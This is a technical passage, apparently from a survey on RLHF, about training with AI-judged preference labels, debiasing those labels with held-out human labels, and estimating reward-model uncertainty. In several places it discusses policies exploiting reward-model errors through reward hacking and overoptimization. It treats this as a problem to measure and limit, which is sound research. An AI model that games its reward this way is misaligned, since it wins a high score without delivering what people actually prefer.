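One of Tao and Li's checks makes their whole comparison hard to interpret. They trained a policy only on the pairs where the small model had contradicted the human labeller, so every label was the opposite of a person's choice. The gold reward still rose by 1.79 over the untuned model, compared with 2.61 when they used all the small model's labels. They point out that human labels are noisy, and that the gold model scored the small model's choice higher on 44% of the contested pairs, but it did not on the other 56%. A simpler explanation is that their recipe begins by fine-tuning the policy on the chosen responses, which teaches it to answer like an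 assistant whichever response the label favours. Since labels that always contradicted people produced over two-thirds of the gain, the experiment is a weak test of label quality.

In the Google results, policy quality also depended little on label accuracy. PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model on 63%. Policies trained on their labels beat the starting model 71% and 68% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues found a significant difference in another test of two policies whose AI labels differed in accuracy, so accuracy matters somewhat.

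Both studies also compare finished policies, and neither tests how far each policy could be optimized before its gold reward fell. Pooling does not remove systematic bias, which would do most of its damage under heavy optimization.

### Letting the reward model label its own data

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model itself to label data instead of a separate judge. The procedure trains a reward model on the labelled pairs, has it predict the preferred response in each unlabelled pair, and keeps the predictions it makes with a probability of at least 0.8. It then retrains the model on the original labelled pairs plus the newly labelled ones, and repeats the cycle. The threshold is essential because a model that trains on all its own predictions just learns to reproduce them.

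He and colleagues trained a reward model built on Llama 3 8B with labels for a sixteenth of roughly 700,000 pairs, and it scored 68.8% on RewardBench. Three rounds of self-labelling raised that to 84.2%, close to the 86.2% it reached with every label. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that started with a quarter of the labels, self-labelling raised the score from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% with all of them. DPO on labels from the improved Gemma reward model also produced a better policy, which scored 2.29 on a chat benchmark, up from 1.76 with the reward model before self-labelling. Some of these gains may come from more training, because the baseline was trained for only one round on the labelled pairs.

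The method assumes that the model is usually right when it is confident, and it adds no new evidence about people's preferences. If the model is well calibrated, at most 20% of the labels above the 80% confidence threshold are wrong. But if the human-labelled set contains no medical questions and the model has learned to favour longer answers, it may prefer a long, wrong medical answer with 90% confidence. That label passes the threshold, and the next round of training increases the model's confidence in it.

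The results include one systematic error that persisted through self-labelling and one that was corrected. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, where guessing would give 50%, the Gemma model scored 36.0% after training on its labelled pairs and 35.7% after three rounds of self-labelling. Training on all the labels brought it only to 37.5%, so the small model may have lacked the capacity to do better. The Llama model rose from 40.8% to 59.2% on the same questions. Self-labelling can therefore repair a systematic error, but the developer cannot tell from the procedure whether it has. He et al. acknowledge that poor early labels can propagate errors, and rely on the threshold to limit this.

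### Subtracting the judge's error

Debiasing needs people and the judge to score some of the same outputs. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's answers people would call good. People score n randomly chosen answers. The AI judge scores those n and also N others, where N is much larger. Let h be the human score of an answer and a the judge's score, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the average human score as

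(average of a over the N answers) + (average of h − a over the n answers)

On average, the first part equals the judge's mean score, and the second equals the human mean score minus the judge's. Adding them cancels the judge's mean and leaves the human mean, however biased the judge is.

The remaining question is how noisy the estimate is. Its variance is

Var(a)/N + Var(h − a)/n

More AI labels shrink only the first term. Human labels alone would give a variance of Var(h)/n, so the method helps only if the difference h − a varies less than h does. With a poor judge, it makes the estimate worse. The remedy is to use only a fraction λ of the judge's score:

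λ · (average of a over the N answers) + (average of h − λa over the n answers)

This is still unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ to zero recovers the human average, so the best λ cannot do worse than human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance at the best λ, which simplifies to

(Var(h)/n) · [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and AI scores. With unlimited AI labels, n/N goes to zero and each human label counts as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels.

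Take a policy whose true score is 0.60, and a judge that passes 85% of the good answers and rejects 75% of the bad ones. The judge correctly passes 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51 of all answers and wrongly passes 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, so its average score is 0.61. It correctly rejects 0.30, which makes its agreement with people 0.51 + 0.30 = 81%. The covariance of the two scores is 0.51 − 0.60 × 0.61 = 0.144, and the squared correlation is

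ρ² = 0.144² / (0.60 × 0.40 × 0.61 × 0.39) = 0.363

The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is 1.57, so 500 human labels count as about 785. The standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points to 1.7.

That result assumes unlimited AI labels. With 5,000 AI labels, the 500 human labels count as about 746, and with 50,000 they count as about 781, so ten AI labels per human label give nearly all the benefit. The choice of λ matters more here. Its best value is about 0.6, and a developer who used the judge's full score would get the equivalent of only about 630 human labels.

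The judge's average of 0.61 is only one point too high in this example, and it is tempting to skip the correction. But the bias depends on the policy, even when the judge's error rates stay the same:

| True score | Judge's average | Agreement | Worth of 500 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 81% | 785 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 83% | 706 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 84% | 621 |

If training raises the true score from 0.60 to 0.90, a gain of 30 points, the raw judge average rises by only 18 points. The judge's labels also become less useful during this training, even though they agree more often with the human labels.

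### A judge at most doubles the human labels

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much AI labels can help when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than people call the model's answers good, then ρ² is at most one half. Any number of AI labels then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

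The limit follows from a short argument. Let b be the share of good answers. Sort the answers by the judge's verdict and let r be the share of good ones within a group. Knowing the verdict leaves a variance of r(1 − r) in the human score, and 1 − ρ² is the average of this leftover variance divided by the original variance, b(1 − b). Now try to guess the human scores from the verdicts. Following the judge gives the right score at most b of the time, by assumption. Calling every answer good is right exactly b of the time, and reversing the judge or calling every answer bad does no better. So no rule is right more often than b. Within a group the best guess is right with probability max(r, 1 − r), which is at least r² + (1 − r)² = 1 − 2r(1 − r). The average of 1 − 2r(1 − r) is therefore at most b, so the leftover variance is at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by b(1 − b) gives

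1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b) ≥ 1/2

The factor is therefore at most 2b. A judge reaches this maximum when it rejects every bad answer and an equal number of good ones.

Dorner and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference with the best λ has the lowest variance of any unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box, provided that people label a random sample. Under these conditions, a different formula can't raise the limit, but a better judge can. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. This can happen where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge.

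In their experiments on exam questions and chat comparisons, the factor stayed below two, often well below, for almost every combination of judge and model. The clear exceptions were strong models judging a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. They report that earlier applications of the method rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

The rate at which an AI judge agrees with people gives a rough estimate of how much its labels will help. When the judge compares two evenly matched models and errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The judge then has to agree with people about 85% of the time to double the effective number of human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of comparisons, which under these assumptions makes 500 human labels count as about 580. To use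 the judge's labels selectively, the paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree. Making 500 labels count as 5,000 would take 97% agreement, far more than people reach with one another on most preference tasks.

The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for many measures of agreement, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The judge in the worked example has 81% agreement, but its ρ² is slightly below 0.4.

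The developer also has to estimate λ from the human labels, which is difficult when there are very few. Arawjo's software pulls the estimate of λ towards a more stable value and does not run on fewer than 15 human labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead accept some bias in exchange for an estimate that varies less. They estimate the judge's error rates together with the model's failure rate, but allow only error rates inside a range that the human labels make plausible. The bias arises because this range can exclude the true rates. Their basic method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that fits separate error rates at different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to 30%, with the largest gains where human labels were fewest.

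### How far the limit carries over to training

The theorem is about estimating one number for one fixed model, so the limit applies in full when a developer pauses training to measure the current policy. As the table shows, the limit also becomes more relevant over a successful run. The policy may start out worse than the judge, but once people like its answers more often than they agree with the judge, the factor cannot exceed two.

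Learning a reward requires a correction that varies with the kind of answer, not just a correction to the average. Suppose a judge scores long answers 0.1 too high and short ones 0.1 too low, and the policy writes equal numbers of each. The average error is zero, so correcting the average changes nothing. Training on the judge's scores then pushes the policy towards long answers. When 90% of its answers are long, the judge's average score is 0.08 too high. Estimating a separate correction for each kind of answer is difficult because 500 labels spread over many kinds give a noisy estimate for each.

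AI labels may also help more in training than in evaluation, because a reward model has to learn which features of an answer matter, and it can learn much of this from a biased judge. Human labels then only have to adjust the result. Nobody has proved a factor-of-two limit for training, and that figure may be too high or too low. If it held, an AI judge would add at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to a KL budget set by the number of human labels.

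### Debiased DPO

Applying the correction to the training loss instead of the score is one way to make it vary with the answer. The same estimator works on the loss because the loss of any given policy is an average over pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to DPO and traces the idea to survey statistics of the 1970s.

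DPO replaces the difference in reward between two responses A and B with a margin computed from the policy itself:

u = β · {log [π(A|x)/ρ(A|x)] − log [π(B|x)/ρ(B|x)]}

ρ is again the starting policy, not a correlation. The loss is log(1 + e^(−u)) if the label favours A and log(1 + e^u) if it favours B. Xia and colleagues' algorithm has five steps.

1. Sample N pairs of responses from the starting policy and have the AI judge label them.
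2. Have the same judge label the n pairs that people have already labelled.
3. Give each human-labelled pair a weight w, which is how much likelier the policy that wrote the AI-labelled pairs is to produce the two responses than their actual source. If each response is twice as likely, w is 4. When the source's probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart supplies an estimate.
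4. Compute the average loss on the N pairs with the judge's labels. From it, subtract the weighted average, over the n pairs, of the loss with the judge's label minus the loss with the human label.
5. Train the policy to minimize the result.

If the judge and the person agree on a pair, the two losses are equal and the pair adds nothing to the correction. If the person chose A and the judge chose B, the difference is exactly u, and subtracting wu rewards the policy for widening its margin in favour of A. Human labels therefore change the loss only where they contradict the judge. With 1,000 human labels and 80% agreement, the whole correction comes from 200 pairs.

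With this form, a flexible policy could also lower its loss indefinitely by memorizing the few pairs on which people overruled the judge, because −wu keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas an ordinary DPO loss flattens out. Xia and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by assuming that rewards are bounded. A developer has to enforce a similar limit, for instance by capping the margin or stopping training early.

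Xia and colleagues bound the loss of reward compared with the best policy under the same KL penalty. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

(1/βε) · [(v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖]

The first term in the bracket is the error from having only N AI labels. The quantity v measures how flexible the class of policies is. Because of the fourth root, halving this term takes sixteen times as many AI labels (four times, under stronger conditions). AI labels are cheap, so a developer can buy enough of them to make this term small.

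The middle term is the error from the n human labels, scaled by ν, the rate at which the judge and people disagree. It depends only on the ratio ν/n, so 500 human labels with a judge that disagrees 10% of the time give the same error as 2,000 with a judge that disagrees 40% of the time. Extra AI labels don't reduce this term. ν can't fall to zero while people disagree among themselves, because no judge can match them all.

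The last term arises because the two sources of responses differ, and it measures how far the estimated weight ŵ is from the true weight. It disappears when people and the judge label pairs from the same policy, because every weight is then known to be 1. This is a good reason to spend a small labelling budget on the policy's own outputs instead of reusing an old dataset.

The bound is useful for showing how the guarantee scales, but its numerical value is not informative. The theorem assumes that the starting policy gives every response a probability of at least ε. If a response has 100 tokens and each has probability one half, ε is about 10⁻³⁰, so the factor 1/ε in the bound is about 10³⁰. The theorem also doesn't compare the method with training on the human labels alone, so it leaves open whether adding the AI labels makes the result worse.

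### Summaries with 5% to 30% clean labels

Xia and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The AI judge was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that they had deliberately biased towards longer summaries. The "human" labels came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 rather than from people, and the biased judge agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover one model's preferences from another model's labels when those labels have a simple, artificial bias.

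They kept 14,764 prompts and varied the share with clean labels, meaning labels from Haiku. The table gives the percentage of summaries that beat the dataset's reference summaries, judged first by Haiku and then by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training.

| Clean labels | Mixed (Haiku) | Debiased (Haiku) | Mixed (GPT) | Debiased (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 740) | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
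| 10% (about 1,480) | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20% (about 2,950) | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% (about 4,430) | 72.5 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 74.8 |

With clean labels throughout, DPO reached 81.6% under Haiku and 77.2% under GPT.

Debiasing beat mixing in every row, and it improved steadily as clean labels were added. With 5% clean labels, though, its advantage nearly vanished under GPT, the independent evaluator. Debiasing closed 17% of the gap to fully clean labels according to Haiku, but only 5% according to GPT, a difference of 0.4 points with a margin of error of about 1.2 on each figure. These margins exclude variation between training runs, since each figure comes from a single trained policy. Haiku was evaluating policies trained on its own preferences, so the GPT columns are the better guide to general quality. They suggest that about 740 clean labels, some 270 of which contradicted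 the judge, were too few for the correction to have much effect.

The weights for mismatched sources made little difference. At 20% clean labels, setting them all to 1 reduced the result from 74.6% to 74.0% under Haiku, a drop within the margin of error.

A second method in the same work did less well. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's response to the starting policy's, corrects that estimate with the clean labels, and trains on it. Although this objective is unbiased, the policy's win rate under GPT fell from 67.0% to 63.5% as clean labels went from 20% to 30%, while ordinary training on mixed labels reached 68.8%. A variant with an added term for the clean labels did best with 5% clean labels, reaching 72.0% under Haiku and 71.6% under GPT. But Xia and colleagues note that the added term also halves the effective KL penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes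 from better use of the labels.

The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the clean labels alone, so a developer with 740 good labels can't tell from these results whether the other 14,000 are worth having.

### Images, with real human labels

Better evidence comes from image generation. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same loss to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL, two models that generate images by gradually removing noise. Of 5,000 image pairs, 1,250 kept their human labels and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, labelled the rest. Its labels matched human labels about 83% of the time and tended to undervalue photorealism.

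They measured quality mainly with PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the 1,250 human labels alone gave a score of 21.76. Mixing in the AI labels lowered this to 21.71, although two other automatic measures rose. Debiasing gave 21.91, about the same as the 21.88 from human labels on all 5,000 pairs. SDXL followed a similar pattern, scoring 22.57 with the smaller set of human labels alone, 22.61 with mixing, 22.83 with debiasing and 22.84 with all the human labels. On another dataset, where the AI labels agreed with people 93% of the time, debiasing gained much less because there was less bias to remove.

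About 20 people then compared images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the debiased model to the mixed one 57% of the time for visual quality and 54% overall. They preferred the model with four times as many human labels to the debiased one 54% of the time overall. So the debiased model is better than the mixed one, but it matches full human labelling slightly less closely than the automatic scores indicate.

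Pham and colleagues also prove that training converges on the right answer despite the judge's bias when people label a random sample of pairs and the developer knows the sampling rate. Their error bound shrinks as the total number of human and AI labels grows, but the proof requires a limit on the weight of each human label, so it doesn't show that AI labels alone could drive the error to zero. In this version of the loss, the correction on each human-labelled pair has a weight equal to the total number of labels divided by the number of human ones. That weight is 4 when people label a quarter of the pairs and 400 when they label a quarter of one percent. At weights that high, a handful of careless labels can dominate the correction. The plain correction also becomes biased if people label mainly the doubtful outputs instead of a random sample, though *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with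 Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) and other recent work extend the method to labels chosen that way.

The judge also has to be independent of the human labels used to correct it. When the image model trained on the human labels and then labelled pairs itself, debiasing with those same labels raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84. The model had already fitted those labels, so its errors on them were close to zero. The estimated bias was therefore also close to zero, and the model's errors on other pairs went uncorrected. Debiasing a self-labelling reward model should therefore use human labels held back from its training.

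Finally, AI labels sometimes did harm even with debiasing. Pham and colleagues replaced the AI labels with random ones that were right only half the time. Debiased training scored 21.65, better than the 21.56 from mixing but below the 21.76 from human labels alone. Useless labels don't bias the debiased loss, but they add noise. Prediction-powered inference deals with this by lowering λ, the weight on the AI labels, until a useless judge no longer affects the estimate. Neither version of debiased DPO has such a weight, so a developer who uses one should also train a policy on the human labels alone and check which is better.

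## Estimating where the reward model is uncertain

Debiasing corrects an AI judge on the kinds of output that people have labelled. The reward model also scores other kinds, but a score of 2.3 looks the same whether a thousand human labels support it or none do. A developer therefore needs an uncertainty estimate for each score that rises as the supporting human evidence decreases. Several methods provide one, some with almost no extra computation. However, most tests of these methods use outputs similar to the labelled ones, and the estimate matters most for outputs that differ from them.

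### Missing labels and divided opinion

A reward model may give two summaries an even chance because people are split between them, or because it has too few labels to predict what people would choose. More labels help only in the second case. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, separates the two with a standard identity. Take several reward models that all fit the labels, and let p be the probability that each gives to "A beats B". Then

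variance of the label = variance of p across the models + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is epistemic uncertainty. The second is noise in human judgment, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty.

If five reward models all give 50%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. All five predict that people are evenly divided, and more labels would only confirm it. If the five give 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25. But the first term is now 0.128, so about half of the uncertainty comes from missing data.

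A single reward model's scores cannot distinguish pairs that people disagree about from pairs that the labels leave open. Some methods treat a small gap between two scores as a sign of uncertainty, but both kinds of pair can have a small gap. A large gap is weak evidence that the labels settle the comparison, because a reward model can also produce one when it extrapolates to an unfamiliar output.

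### Disagreement among models

The most direct method is ensemble disagreement, usually measured as the standard deviation of the scores from K reward models that differ only in their random seeds. An ensemble needs K times the compute for training and scoring, and K times the memory. For example, using five reward models with 7 billion parameters each means keeping 35 billion parameters in memory while the policy trains.

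Five models is also a small sample for estimating variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for K models, which is 71% for five. If the scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation estimated from five models will fall between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases. Reducing the relative error of the variance to 20% takes 51 models. Ensemble disagreement is much more reliable when averaged over many outputs than when measured on a single output.

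Reward scores have no natural zero, so two reward models can rank every output identically while one scores everything three points higher. The models would then appear to disagree widely on every output, even though their rankings are the same. *RewardUQ* prevents this with an extra training term that pulls the scores of each pair of outputs towards a sum of zero.

Cheaper versions share most of the network:

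- *Several heads on one model.* The language model runs once and turns the output into a list of features. Small separate networks then each compute a score from those features. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads and penalizes each for straying from its random starting point, which keeps them different where the data are silent. The extra cost is tiny, but every head relies on the same features.
- *Several adapters.* Each ensemble member has its own small set of extra weights throughout the network, so members can learn different features. *RewardUQ* uses eight. They share one copy of the main model, but each output needs eight passes through it.
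- *Dropout.* The developer trains one model, switches off a random part of it, scores the output, and repeats. *RewardUQ* applies this to a policy trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward, and draws 20 random patterns just before the final layer. The main network then has to run only once per output, though training it costs far more than training heads.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

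In most reward models, the last layer is a weighted sum. The network turns a prompt and output into d features, φ, and the score is θᵀφ, where θ is a list of learned weights. If the features are fixed, the uncertainty in the score comes only from uncertainty in θ, which can be calculated with a formula.

Before any labels arrive, suppose each weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Simplify a human label to a measurement of the score difference between two outputs, with normal noise of variance 1. Pair i has the feature difference δᵢ = φ(Aᵢ) − φ(Bᵢ), and its label is mᵢ = θᵀδᵢ + noise. After n labels, the log probability of θ is, up to a constant,

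−½ [θᵀθ + (m₁ − θᵀδ₁)² + … + (mₙ − θᵀδₙ)²]

This is quadratic in θ, so θ still has a normal distribution. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix that multiplies θ on both sides:

Σ = I + δ₁δ₁ᵀ + … + δₙδₙᵀ

The score of a new output is θᵀφ, and its variance is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ. The uncertainty is the square root:

u = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

The labels mᵢ have dropped out, so u depends only on which pairs were compared, and developers cannot use it to detect labels that are wrong or contradict each other. But u stays high in directions where nobody has compared anything, which is the property they want most. With 4,096 features and 1,000 human comparisons, u keeps its starting value in at least 3,096 independent directions.

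The uncertainty estimate requires little extra computation. The developer inverts Σ once, and each score then takes one pass through the reward model plus about d² multiplications. For 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, while the pass itself takes billions of multiplications.

Real labels are choices, which carry less information than this derivation assumes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each δᵢδᵢᵀ gets a weight of p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. *RewardUQ* omits the weights because they change whenever θ does, so using them would require recomputing the sum over all the data. Omitting them makes u too small by a factor of two or more once there are many labels. u is still useful for ranking outputs, but its size means little until someone has checked it against held-out human labels.

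Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive nearly the same formula in a different way. They prove that, with high probability, the true reward differs from the predicted reward by at most b·u plus a constant. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice they tune b by experiment. Their matrix sums the features of each response separately instead of the difference between the two, which can overstate the evidence. If every labelled pair consists of two French answers, French counts as thoroughly covered in their matrix, although no comparison has shown whether people prefer French to English. The differences δᵢ are zero in that direction, so these pairs add no such evidence to the matrix Σ above.

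### Counting human and AI labels separately

A reward model with two features, length and humour, illustrates what happens when AI labels are added to this matrix. People label 100 pairs of outputs, and each pair differs by one unit of length and not at all in humour. Σ then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty u is 1/√101, or about 0.10, along length and remains at its initial value of 1.0 along humour.

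Now an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs that differ by one unit of humour, and the developer adds them to Σ as if people had labelled them. The second diagonal entry becomes 10,001, and u along humour falls to about 0.01. The reward then appears ten times more certain for humour, which no person has judged, than for length, which people have judged 100 times.

The calculation is wrong because it treats the errors in the 10,000 labels as independent. Suppose instead that the judge overvalues or undervalues humour by a fixed amount that the developer doesn't know, with a standard deviation of τ = 0.5. The AI labels then count for at most 1/τ² = 4 human labels, however many there are, and u along humour cannot fall below 1/√5, or about 0.45. Estimating τ, like debiasing, requires outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

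Human and AI labels should therefore go into separate matrices. When u is high under the human matrix but low under the AI matrix, the reward depends on AI labels that nobody has checked. Such outputs are good candidates for human labels. Labels that a reward model assigned to its own data belong in the AI matrix.

The same rule applies to ensembles. If every member trains on the pooled data, they will all learn from the same 10,000 labels to score humour as the judge does, and their scores will agree. A developer who wants ensemble disagreement to reflect human evidence has to train a second ensemble on the human labels alone, which takes little compute with last-layer features.

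### Intervals from held-out human scores

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's measured errors to put an interval around each new prediction. The developer sets aside n outputs that people have scored, records how far each prediction missed, and sorts the misses from smallest to largest. For an acceptable failure rate α, the interval extends on both sides of the new prediction by the miss at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 outputs and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest miss. If that miss is 0.8 points, the interval is the predicted score plus or minus 0.8.

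This interval contains the human score at least 90% of the time. The only assumption, called exchangeability, is that the new output is as likely as any of the other 99 to have the largest miss, the second largest, and so on. Its miss then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the hundred. The method needs only human scores held back from training, with no extra models.

The plain version gives every output an interval of the same width, so it doesn't show where the reward model is uncertain. Later versions let the width vary. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine of these on three AI judges, aiming for a 90% hit rate. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one of the best methods produced intervals averaging 2.6 points wide for human ratings of a summary's coherence on a 1-to-5 scale, and 0.7 points wide for consistency. On reasoning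 tasks, with only about 100 outputs for calibration, its hit rate fell to 84–86%, and Sheng and colleagues suspect that the calibration sets were too small.

### Asking the judge again

A developer can ask an AI judge the same question several times and treat variation in its verdicts as uncertainty. Ten verdicts cost ten times as much as one. They also come from the same judge, with the same training and biases, so the variation reflects only the randomness of sampling.

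Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both. Every judge ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, so high reliability was to be expected, and a developer learns almost nothing by repeating a verdict at this setting. Swapping the order of the answers takes one extra call and would have exposed the bias.

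A judge model that rates more consistently can still agree less with humans. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave identical ratings across three runs 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama's ratings correlated less with human ratings. Adding a second judge can reveal more disagreement than rerunning the first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency within a judge at temperature 1 and 76% agreement between judges.

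Asking a model judge the same question several times can still reveal that it is unreliable. On a chat benchmark, *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured self-agreement of only 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1, where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual standard. Single verdicts from judges this inconsistent deserve little trust, though consistency alone doesn't make a judge trustworthy.

### Two comparisons on fixed datasets

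*RewardUQ* compares heads, adapters, dropout and the last-layer estimate. It trains them on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tests them on RewardBench. Each method puts an interval around each score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two outputs don't overlap. With T correct predictions, of which C are confident, and F wrong ones, of which D are confident, the main measure is

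C/(T + 0.2F) − D/(F + 0.2T)

The last-layer estimate was best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The last-layer estimate and the heads did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features, when they used features from a general language model, but improved greatly when they started from Skywork's reward models, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Most earlier studies had started from general models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that they would have gotten better results with a reward model.

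This helps a developer with few labels, who can take the features from someone else's reward model and fit the last layer with a few thousand human labels. But the last-layer formula treats the features as fixed, so u doesn't include any error in them.

This measure needs some caution because it can barely penalize useless intervals. A model that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident in only 2 of its 20 errors scores 0.42. If it were confident about every pair, it would still score 0.40. Calibration is a separate test. A model is well calibrated if, among pairs where it predicts an 80% chance, people make the predicted choice about 80% of the time. The *expected calibration error* sorts predictions into groups and averages the gap between predicted and actual rates. In *RewardUQ* it was typically below 0.10 for all methods, lower than the 0.145 for a reward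 model on familiar data in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). But a model that always predicts the average rate has a calibration error of zero, so low error alone does not show that a method can tell the outputs apart.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests methods of estimating uncertainty. Each method ranks the test outputs by uncertainty, keeps the more certain half, and predicts their ratings. The table gives R², the share of variation in those ratings that the predictions explain.

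| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Plain conformal intervals | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Their own method trains the reward model to predict quantiles of the human rating instead of a single value. With ten bands between quantiles, each should contain the rating 10% of the time. For every output in a calibration set (a fifth of the training data), they count how many adjoining bands it takes to reach the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of bands. Every new interval then uses the number of bands that was enough for 90% of these outputs, so it is wider where the bands are wider.

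R² understates how well some of the simpler methods do. On HelpSteer, the half of the outputs that dropout selects has an R² barely above that of a random half, but its squared error is 0.437, against 0.611 for the random half. The outputs dropout selects have more similar ratings, which leaves less variation to explain. The new method still has the lowest squared error, at 0.387.

A more serious problem is that the intervals measure how much ratings vary for outputs of a given kind, and much of that variation is noise in human judgment. On an output unlike any in the data, the network extrapolates its quantiles just as it would extrapolate a single score, and nothing ensures that the interval widens. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they don't train a policy in the reported experiments, and they acknowledge that a severe shift in the outputs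 could make the intervals unreliable. *RewardUQ* doesn't include policy training either.

### When the policy moves

A calibration guarantee relies on new outputs being exchangeable with the calibration set, and training can break this condition by favoring outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose 95% of the starting policy's outputs are ordinary, with errors below half a point, and 5% are long lists that the reward model overrates by two points. An interval of plus or minus half a point around the predicted reward then contains the true reward 95% of the time. Because lists score well, training makes them more common. Once they are 60% of the outputs, the interval contains the true reward only 40% of the time, although neither the reward model nor its intervals have changed.

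Best-of-n sampling makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so intervals fail at most n times as often on the selected outputs as on the starting policy's outputs. Intervals that fail 10% of the time on the starting policy could therefore fail every time at n = 10. To guarantee a 10% failure rate for best-of-100, a developer would need intervals that fail only 0.1% of the time on the starting policy, and calibrating those takes at least 999 human-scored outputs. Their width would depend on the largest errors in that set, so they might well be too wide to use.

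Measures that depend on distance from the labelled data should be more reliable, and Zhang and colleagues tested this during reinforcement learning. They used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization, and compared uncertainty with the gap between proxy and gold reward as training went on. The correlation was 0.98 on dialogue and 0.99 on summaries for the last-layer estimate, and 0.98 and 0.91 for an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models. With three 3-billion-parameter models it was 0.79 on dialogue and −0.59 on summaries, where the small models' scores tended to differ less as the gap widened, and using five of them didn't solve the problem.

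The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the gap and the uncertainty both tend to rise over a training run. The number of training steps might have correlated with the gap almost as well. The result supports using average uncertainty as a warning that the policy is leaving the labelled region, but it doesn't show that u identifies which individual outputs have inflated scores.

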